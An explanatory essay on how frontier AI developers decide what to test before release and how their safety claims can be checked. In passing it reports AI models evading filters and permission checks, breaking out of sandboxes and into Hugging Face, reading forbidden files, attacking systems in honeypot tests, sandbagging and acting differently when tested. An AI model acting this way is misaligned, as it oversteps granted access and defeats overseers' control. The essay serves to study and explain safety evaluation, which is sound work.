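# How AI developers decide what to test before release, and how their safety claims can be checked

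## What is tested before release, and what companies claim about it

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, the company's staff test it for serious dangers, such as the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon, to break into well-defended computers, or to work against the people who run it. Laws in California and the European Union now impose some duties on developers, but the company still makes most of the choices about the scope of testing, which covers the dangers to test for, the versions of the model to test, the test conditions and the amount of effort. The company then publishes its conclusions, some of which go well beyond any test result.

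Developers test models before release by running evaluations, which are defined tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. For example, Anthropic asks its models to write a complete plan for acquiring a dangerous virus, then scores the plans.

### One model, from training to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 together with Claude Fable 5.1, the same model behind stricter filters. Much of what outsiders know about the testing comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which is more than 200 pages long. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

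The testing began during training. Anthropic saves copies of a model as it trains, called snapshots, and evaluates several of them. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens scores badly whether or not it knows the answer. Testing this version is a form of elicitation, which means trying to get the strongest performance a model can give. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generally gave its biology testers an earlier helpful-only snapshot with web search, research tools and extra time to reason. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

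OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported the details in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the model stays in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with no internet connection. OpenAI relies on containment here because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm, and it tightened the containment after a model broke out during an evaluation in July. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

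Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. At OpenAI, a model in internal deployment is no longer confined to a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Employees use it for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily staff can monitor it, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions.

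After that, daily use also serves as a test, and sometimes a better one. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited staff use of a model it had trained for very long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI therefore paused access and built new evaluations based on what it had seen. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found that, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, the model got around safety filters or permission checks to finish a user's task.

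Developers mostly bring in outside testers towards the end of pre-release testing. For its most capable models, OpenAI adds third-party tests before public release, along with automated attacks on the safeguards and another review of the alerts from internal use. Anthropic gave outside testers several versions of Mythos 5.1, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, checked how far the model could automate AI research. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

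A system card is published only at release, when employees may already have been using the model for some time. Anthropic covers part of this gap with risk reports, periodic documents in which a developer makes its case for how large the risks from its models are. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months and includes unreleased models that it thinks pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did. The August 2026 report, for example, covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and Anthropic later updated it for Mythos 5.1 in that model's system card.

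Developers face growing pressure to document safety earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error phase of training. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

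### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends running such tests when the model is at its most powerful, usually before the developer adds protections. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virus-planning tasks, where Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. In another test, the model has to produce DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, and it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic doubts that this test reflects biological reality and plans to drop it.

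Human ratings are no more consistent. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, which on this scale means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0.

These results matter because a developer's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has thresholds named High and Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, but not as able to replace the rare experts a team would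 need to invent new ones.

Tests of tendencies measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users or ignores their instructions, rather than what it can do at its limit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three methods: fixed sets of test situations, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Claude Mythos 5, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which older model it is compared with. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness. Running the same test more times will not remove this error.

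Safeguards are the protections a developer places around a model, such as filters, monitoring and access limits. Fable 5.1, for example, has filters that stop it from answering certain biology questions. Testers attack the safeguards and count how many attacks succeed. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak (a technique for getting past the safeguards) of critical severity in Fable 5.1, and accepted that the filters would also block some harmless requests. The Frontier Model Forum advises repeating safeguard tests whenever the protections change or the model gains a new tool.

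Fable and Mythos show why it is worth keeping these tests separate. They have identical weights, the numbers that training produces, so a finding about the underlying capabilities of one also holds for the other. But Anthropic relaxes some of Fable's filters for the vetted customers who use Mythos, so findings about those filters do not carry over. Those findings would also be of little use if someone stole the weights and ran the model without any filters.

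### Four claims in one announcement

Release announcements tend to run together claims of quite different kinds. Here is an invented one, for an imaginary model:

> Before releasing Model X, we completed every evaluation that our safety framework requires. The model scored 0.62 on our virology planning test, below our threshold of 0.80. With our safeguards in place, the remaining risk of catastrophic misuse is low. Our safety practices lead the industry.

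A company's claim that it completed every required evaluation is a claim about procedure. Dated test logs, a record of which version the staff tested and the signatures of those who approved the release would confirm it, and one missing or late evaluation would refute it. This makes it the easiest of the claims to check, provided that somebody outside the company can see the records. The wording can still mislead readers. In the summary of its findings on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final snapshot, but two pages later it explains that several of the biology scores come from the earlier helpful-only snapshot. A narrow reading of "section" may reconcile the two statements, but somebody who read only the summary would think that all the scores came from the final snapshot. A company can also truthfully claim to have completed every required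 evaluation when its framework requires very little.

The score of 0.62 is a claim about a test result, which an outside tester could check by running the same tasks on the same version of the model with the same harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and retries during a task. A rerun that scored 0.75 would cast doubt on the reported figure. If a more skilful team got 0.85 out of the same model, the company's 0.62 could still be an honest record of its test, but it would be a poor measure of what the model can do, and comparing it with the threshold would be useless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* warns that even small changes in the wording of a prompt can produce large differences in scores. It also suggests publishing some of the test questions and hiding the rest, so that experts can judge the test without the answers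 leaking into the training of later models.

No single test can confirm that the remaining risk is low. That claim rests on an argument about what the model can do, how well the safeguards hold, who would try to misuse it and how much harm would follow, and a mistake at any step can invalidate it. Evidence in favour would include failed attacks by capable outsiders and a published argument in which critics could find no serious gap. Failed attacks are limited evidence, however. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent (with no successes in *n* attempts, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3/*n*), and a popular model will face far more than 300 attempts, some from people more skilled than the testers. A reliable jailbreak for the dangerous requests or a serious incident would be strong evidence against the claim.

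Developers do revise such claims. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", where it had earlier said "very low". It attributed the change to uncertainty following recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic deserves credit for making the change without waiting for a catastrophe, but its earlier, more confident wording did not last long once new information emerged.

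The claim to lead the industry is different because it is also about other companies. The closest real example is in Anthropic's policy of July 2026: "We broadly expect to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks" from AI. The context narrows this considerably. The sentence appears among the company's plans for AI that can automate research and development, and Anthropic immediately adds that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. The forecast is about practices and leaves open whether the resulting models will be safe.

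Confirming the invented company's claim would require an agreed list of practices and comparable evidence from every major developer, including evidence that rivals keep confidential. Published scorecards supply only part of this. The claim is also hard to refute, because if a rival turned out to have better security, the company could reply that it leads on monitoring. Anthropic's wording is even harder to test, because "broadly" allows exceptions and the sentence states an expectation rather than a fact. A claim of leading practice can be tested only when the company names the practices and the date. Even then, the claim only compares the company with its rivals, so it could be true even if the industry as a whole were reckless.

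### The developer's own word

In all four cases, the first and often the only evidence comes from the company making the claim, which also chooses the tests. If the company has not yet worked out how to test for something, the absence of bad results tells a reader little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, acknowledges that its approach to assessing harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. The company also holds the data and decides how to interpret them. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could conduct influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. These objections are reasonable, but a company has more reason to look for such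 objections when the score is inconvenient.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made a related complaint about the next model in the series, arguing that Anthropic should say what higher number would have triggered its upper biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed that threshold, but disputed the company's judgement on automated research, citing an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which it distinguishes from a doubling of researchers' productivity, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Even so, Anthropic both sets the threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it.

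The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also gains from releasing it. Anthropic admits in its policy that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", yet its chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. A company's published account of a model's safety can be too favourable without anyone lying, if staff stop testing a little sooner when the results look reassuring.

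The developer's evidence is still useful, because its staff can test versions that the public never sees, look inside the model, compare snapshots and read the logs of internal use. Outsiders have had much less access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, third-party evaluators have mostly worked through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on what happens inside the company. Developers also publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, that it might be harder to monitor, and that it had exploited a flaw in an outside partner's sandbox to read files it should not have reached. A company has little reason to invent findings like these, so they deserve more trust than its reassurances, but they don't show whether it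 left anything out.

Some developers have started to give outsiders part of their own access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This partly answers the objection that the developer holds all the data. It does not settle how independent an evaluator can be of the company that grants it access, a question Huo (2026) raised in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

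## How company policies set the scope of testing

A developer's safety framework is the closest thing to a written record of how it decides what to test. Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at the AI summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one. The companies borrow openly from each other. For example, OpenAI credits Meta with part of its method for choosing which dangers to consider, and notes that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

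Under every framework, the company has to decide which dangers to test for, which models get a full round of tests, when to test them, and how much effort to put in. Some of the answers are numbers or lists that an outsider could check. Others depend on the judgement of a few people inside the company, and Anthropic leaves many more of its answers to such judgement than it did in 2023.

### The rules OpenAI is working under

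OpenAI is rewriting its rules, so it takes some work to find out which ones apply. It published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but announced on 18 August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). By then OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and during a test an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

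OpenAI does not seem to have published the replacement yet, so the April 2025 version is very probably still in force. When OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical, it still linked to that version. Its *Safety* news page lists no new framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the April 2025 version's three categories of dangerous capabilities, with the same High and Critical levels.

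This is awkward for OpenAI, which wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. For that level, the 2025 version mostly requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but the two documents do not cover the same dangers.

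### Choosing the dangers

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI routinely tests for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research, including work on the model itself). It calls these Tracked Categories. OpenAI adds a danger to the list if it meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm in this area.
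2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to put it right.

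These criteria explain two changes that OpenAI made in 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion, which did not fit its definition of severe harm, and left the problem to its usage rules and its monitoring for influence operations. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of Research Categories, which are dangers it studies but does not test every model for. OpenAI said it made this change because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

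I would expect most readers to accept four of the criteria fairly easily, but measurability is odd.

A danger can stay off the routine testing list because nobody has a good test for it, however much harm it could do. OpenAI lists sandbagging, where a model does worse in a test than it would in real use, only as a Research Category, although it could make the results unreliable in all three tracked categories. OpenAI responds to sandbagging by either finding a way of testing that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

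OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, sets a lower threshold for harm and covers more risks. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which makes the financial threshold more than a hundred times lower. The risks it covers are cyberattacks, weapons (including nuclear and radiological ones), loss of control and harmful manipulation. With harmful manipulation, the law brought back persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped a year earlier, under another name. But OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing before it, so its inclusion doesn't guarantee that anyone will test for it before release.

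Anthropic currently has four capability thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, such as a model that could sabotage the training of its successors. The fourth covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the one area in which OpenAI has placed a model at its highest level. Anthropic still tests for cyberattack capabilities, but a high score would not by itself meet any threshold in its policy.

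Ease of measurement also affects what Anthropic tests. Its research threshold mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess. Its better reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

Other developers drew up different lists in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised that September, covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it reserved the highest risk level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 had two headings, malicious use and loss of control.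 A company could therefore have passed every test in its own framework without testing for a danger that a rival routinely tested for.

### Deciding which models need a full round

A developer produces far more versions of its models than it can test thoroughly, so it needs a rule for when a new one differs enough to deserve a full round. Anthropic's rule used to rest on effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in how efficiently the training methods use it. If a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic has changed the rule, and the testing that goes with it, as follows:

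| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an assessment is due | At 4 times the effective compute, or after three months | At 4 times the effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements | Every three to six months, plus an extra analysis for a "significantly more capable" model |
| What staff must produce | Results on tests specified in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from the thresholds | An analysis of each threat and of the overall risk |
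| Effort | Specific amounts, such as 1 per cent of compute for elicitation | Enough to match the likely efforts of attackers | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |

The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer. A model that passed its tests was supposed to stay below the danger level even if effective compute grew sixfold. The next assessment was due after a fourfold increase, so it should have come before anyone could train a dangerous model. This only works if someone can predict how abilities will grow with effective compute. In 2024, Anthropic decided that the science was not mature enough for that and dropped the fixed buffer.

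The 2024 version also reversed the burden of proof. When tests are specified in advance, a model counts as safe unless it does too well on one of them. An affirmative case requires staff to argue from all the evidence that the model is sufficiently far from a threshold, so a lack of alarming scores is not enough. This standard is stricter on paper, but how strict it is in practice depends on how sceptical the people judging the argument are, and at Anthropic they work for the company.

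These judgements became harder as the models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, and it revised that version four times by July. Two of those revisions reworded the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

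Suppose, for example, that Anthropic trains a model with twice the computing power of the last one it fully assessed, using methods that are 2.5 times as efficient. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 2 × 2.5 = 5. This is above the 2024 rule's threshold of four, so under that rule the model needed a full assessment, regardless of the company's own judgment.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's obligations depend on judgments about the model rather than on the same figure. If Anthropic releases the model, it must publish an analysis if the model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks the company has already analysed in public. Otherwise, the model can wait for the next risk report, which may be months away. For a model that only staff use, Anthropic must decide whether the risks of misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models. If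 it decides that they do, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion. The one firm minimum here is that the risk report must always cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The old rule depended partly on judgment, because a company knows how much computing power it used but has to estimate the gain in efficiency. If Anthropic's staff had put that gain at 1.9 instead of 2.5, effective compute would have grown by a factor of only 3.8 and the rule would not have applied. They would still have had to write down a number that somebody could later dispute.

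Setting the threshold as a multiple also means that tests automatically become more frequent when progress speeds up. Anthropic gives ninefold growth in effective compute as an illustration of a normal year, and at that rate it quadruples in about seven and a half months (log 4 ÷ log 9 = 0.63 years). If AI sped up research so that two years of progress took one, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and quadruple in less than four months. Assessments would then fall due twice as often, without anyone having to notice the change and amend the policy. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in May 2024, had a similar rule: the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

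OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its scope with a description instead of a multiple. It covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. It also includes an existing model deployed under new conditions, such as when OpenAI publishes its weights or lets customers fine-tune it. The company's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

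OpenAI's framework covers smaller updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but somebody has to test an update to find out whether it does. The Frontier Governance Framework partly addresses this problem. It allows, but does not require, OpenAI to run lighter evaluations when it updates a model or has reason to think that the risks have changed, and to use the results to decide whether more work is necessary. OpenAI has also committed to considering every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs an update, unless it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

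### Moving the tests earlier

Release was the natural deadline for testing when the public was the main source of risk. But a model that can do research or break into computers may cause harm while only staff have access to it, and companies have gradually changed their frameworks to account for this.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework partly covers models before their release. OpenAI runs the automated tests on every covered model before deployment. If it forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, it picks a checkpoint from training and applies the framework to it. A model with High capability in cybersecurity also needs protections against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, and a model with Critical capability in any category needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The weakness of this design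 is that the earlier tests begin only if the company already suspects that a model is dangerous.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety documentation that would avoid this weakness, because developers would need it for every frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not anyone suspected the model. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved, and the company is still working on a framework to turn them into formal practice. It accepts that a rigorous safety case will be harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

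In a safety case, the developer starts from the conclusion it wants to defend rather than from a list of tests. The conclusion might be that a training run can continue without serious risk of sabotage by the model. The developer breaks this into smaller claims and looks for evidence for each, and any claim without evidence shows where a test is missing. If it claims that the model is too weak to sabotage anything important, it needs capability tests with very good elicitation. If it claims instead that monitoring would catch an attempt, it has to test the monitoring, ideally against a model that is trying to evade it.

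The necessary tests therefore change as models improve. Anthropic expects its early safety arguments about misaligned AI to be fairly simple and to depend heavily on what the model cannot do. Later it expects to need evidence about the model's tendencies, restrictions on its access and close monitoring of its work. Anthropic thinks that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the analysis should also consider whether they have manipulated the evidence.

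OpenAI already reviews models before internal deployment and before release. The September proposal would add a third point at which missing evidence could hold a model back. OpenAI has so far published guidelines rather than binding rules for the earliest of the three.

AI developers still publish little about their internal use of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter of less than a page on internal deployment, although a later section uses records of internal coding work to forecast misbehaviour. The Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms.

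If Anthropic starts using a high-risk model internally between two risk reports, it undertakes to explain in the next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This helps outsiders hold the company to account later, but gives them no chance to object beforehand. Google DeepMind, by contrast, extended its safety case reviews in September 2025 to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

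### How much effort

OpenAI's standard for elicitation is that tests should approximate everything a determined adversary could get out of the model. This means using the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI is going to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, since attackers would be able to. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

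OpenAI releases models more often than it used to, and testing every model thoroughly would be slow, so it splits its evaluations into two kinds. Scalable evaluations are automated, and each has an "indicative threshold", a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. Deep dives are slower studies that check what the automated tests found. They include attacks by human experts, laboratory experiments in biology and evaluations by outside organisations.

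Every covered model goes through the automated tests, and staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a capabilities report. The group can then conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. If all the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may end the review there.

As with medical screening, missing a danger is more serious than raising a false alarm. A deep dive can correct a false alarm with some time and money, but if an automated test misses a dangerous ability, there may be no deep dive to find it. The design is therefore sensible only if the automated tests err on the side of alarm. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate them and reports that it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule that out. Both precautions help, but the company also decides how often to use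 them.

Anthropic has replaced a numerical requirement for elicitation with descriptions of the effort required. The earlier rule of spending 1 per cent of compute was crude, since a skilful team can achieve more with less, and Anthropic was right that such figures go out of date. Matching the likely efforts of attackers is a better standard in principle, but it is harder to check. An outsider with access to the records could have quickly verified the 1 per cent, whereas honest experts could disagree at length about what attackers are likely to do. The current version promises "significant effort", and it seems unlikely that a company would admit to falling short of that.

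xAI went furthest towards fixed numbers. Its August 2025 framework named public benchmarks and set limits on the results. One of them was MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, and xAI's condition for deployment was a dishonesty rate below one in two. Anybody with access to the model could check this. But a model that lied in 49 per cent of the test cases would have met the condition, so a precise rule can still be a very weak one.

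### Fixed rules or judgement

In 2024, Anthropic argued for a more flexible scope because tests chosen in advance could become outdated. They could miss new risks, or flag a model as dangerous long before it was. Its best tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each one beforehand had become impractical. The three-month cycle also pushed teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

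Changes in training methods have also weakened the link between computing power and danger. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training. A rule based only on computing power would tend to miss those gains. Anthropic's 2024 rule caught some of them with its six-month limit, but waiting six months to test would have been unwise if a company learned of a sudden jump in ability in the second month.

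The main argument against flexible scope is that the company can narrow it without outsiders noticing. When Anthropic decides that a model is not "significantly more capable", it does not write a full assessment. This can happen without bad faith. Busy staff who are fairly confident about a model will be inclined to find the difference insignificant, particularly if a full assessment would delay the release.

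Fixed rules make lapses visible. In its review of the first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance. It may well have been right about the risk, and the extra three days improved the evaluations. But it could report these lapses only because the policy set a deadline and a numerical buffer, and it would have much less to report under the current wording.

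Developers can also misjudge scope. Constantin reported that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Choosing which models to monitor is similar to choosing which to test, although monitoring is a safeguard and not a test. Afterwards, OpenAI adopted a firmer rule that made the monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model, which required roughly 20 per cent extra computing.

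Much of the disagreement goes away once the decision about when to test is separated from the choice of tests. The argument about stale tests is convincing, but it applies only to the choice of tests. A virology quiz goes out of date when models start to get full marks, but a rule requiring a full round of testing at four times the effective compute does not go out of date in the same way. The complaint about rushed work is a reason for a longer interval, and the gains from reasoning are a reason to add more triggers, but neither is a reason to have no number. A company could keep a multiple as a minimum, let its experts choose the tests, and leave them free to order extra rounds whenever they are worried.

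Anthropic has to publish a risk report at least every six months that covers every publicly available model. This constraint is easy to check, but it does little to guarantee testing of a model that is released just after a report and that the company considers only slightly better than the last one. Anthropic also promises to explain how it chooses which risks to assess, and OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing for its major deployments, but neither promises to list the models it decided did not need a full round of testing, or to give its reasons.

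## How developers decide that an area needs more testing

After a developer has chosen which dangers to test for, the early results largely determine how far the testing goes. Developers often stop after a low score on a cheap test. For example, if a model cannot answer hard questions about viruses, even when skilled testers have tried to get the best out of it, it is unlikely to be much help in making one. After a high score, the staff know only that they can't yet rule the danger out, because a model may know a great deal of virology and still be unable to get an amateur through weeks of failed laboratory work.

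### From a quiz to a decision

With biology as the example, the usual sequence is roughly this:

1. Staff run an automated test, such as a set of virology questions with known answers. It is cheap enough to repeat on many snapshots.
2. If the score is above a level they chose beforehand, they stop treating the model as clearly safe in this area and keep testing.
3. They set longer tasks that are closer to the real danger, such as planning how to acquire a virus from start to finish.
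4. Experts try to produce a workable plan for causing harm with the model, then rate how much it helped. This is a form of red-teaming, in which people deliberately play the attacker.
5. Researchers run trials with people to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it.
6. The company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or applies the stronger protections without a firm answer.

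The later steps cost much more, but they give a better measure of what a real person could do with the model. Developers sometimes skip some of them. For example, Anthropic may leave out uplift trials for a model that is not more capable than the best existing models, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

Reaching a preset score is only one reason to test an area further. Staff should also look further when a model gets close to full marks, because a saturated test like this no longer shows how much better the model might be. A large jump over the previous model is another warning, since the existing protections may not be strong enough for the new one. Surprising behaviour is also a warning, such as a model solving a task by a route that the testers thought they had closed. A new use can also create a need for more testing in an area that looked settled. For example,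 earlier tests of a chatbot are weak evidence about the same model connected to automated laboratory equipment.

Test results can also conflict. The chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, disagreed about whether it was useless or as good as a specialist. But small differences may be noise. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology questions, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful, and they would not have been a good reason to order a laboratory trial.

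### What a clean result can hide

In some tests, the hoped-for result is that nothing happens, as when a filter holds against 300 attacks or a model passes up 300 chances to misbehave. The rough limit of 3/*n* for such a clean result has a short derivation. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

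(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After n independent trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 such trials the bound is 1 per cent, and a failure rate that high would produce 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure.

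The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the tester notices every failure. Real tests usually break all three assumptions to some extent. If a tester writes 30 attacks and rewords each one ten times, the 300 trials provide much less information than 300 separate attacks. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same attack, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. That leaves about 55 effective trials and raises the bound to about 5.5 per cent. If an automated grader also misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to about 11 per cent.

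Attackers are a worse problem because they search for weak points instead of choosing their attempts at random. When one of them finds a weak point, the others can copy the method. A larger random sample won't fix this, so developers also need skilled people to attack their safeguards.

In its work on Astra, for example, OpenAI built honeypot tests after the Hugging Face incident. These tests give a model a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, took the opportunity in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't tell how low Astra's failure rate is. If there were only 20, Astra would still clearly be better than Sol, because a model with a 56 per cent failure rate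 would pass all 20 less than once in ten million tries. But Astra's failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if there were 3,000 tests.

### When another test is worth its cost

A company can always run one more test, so it needs a reason to stop. Another test is worth considering if the model could plausibly be above or below the threshold and the company would act differently in each case.

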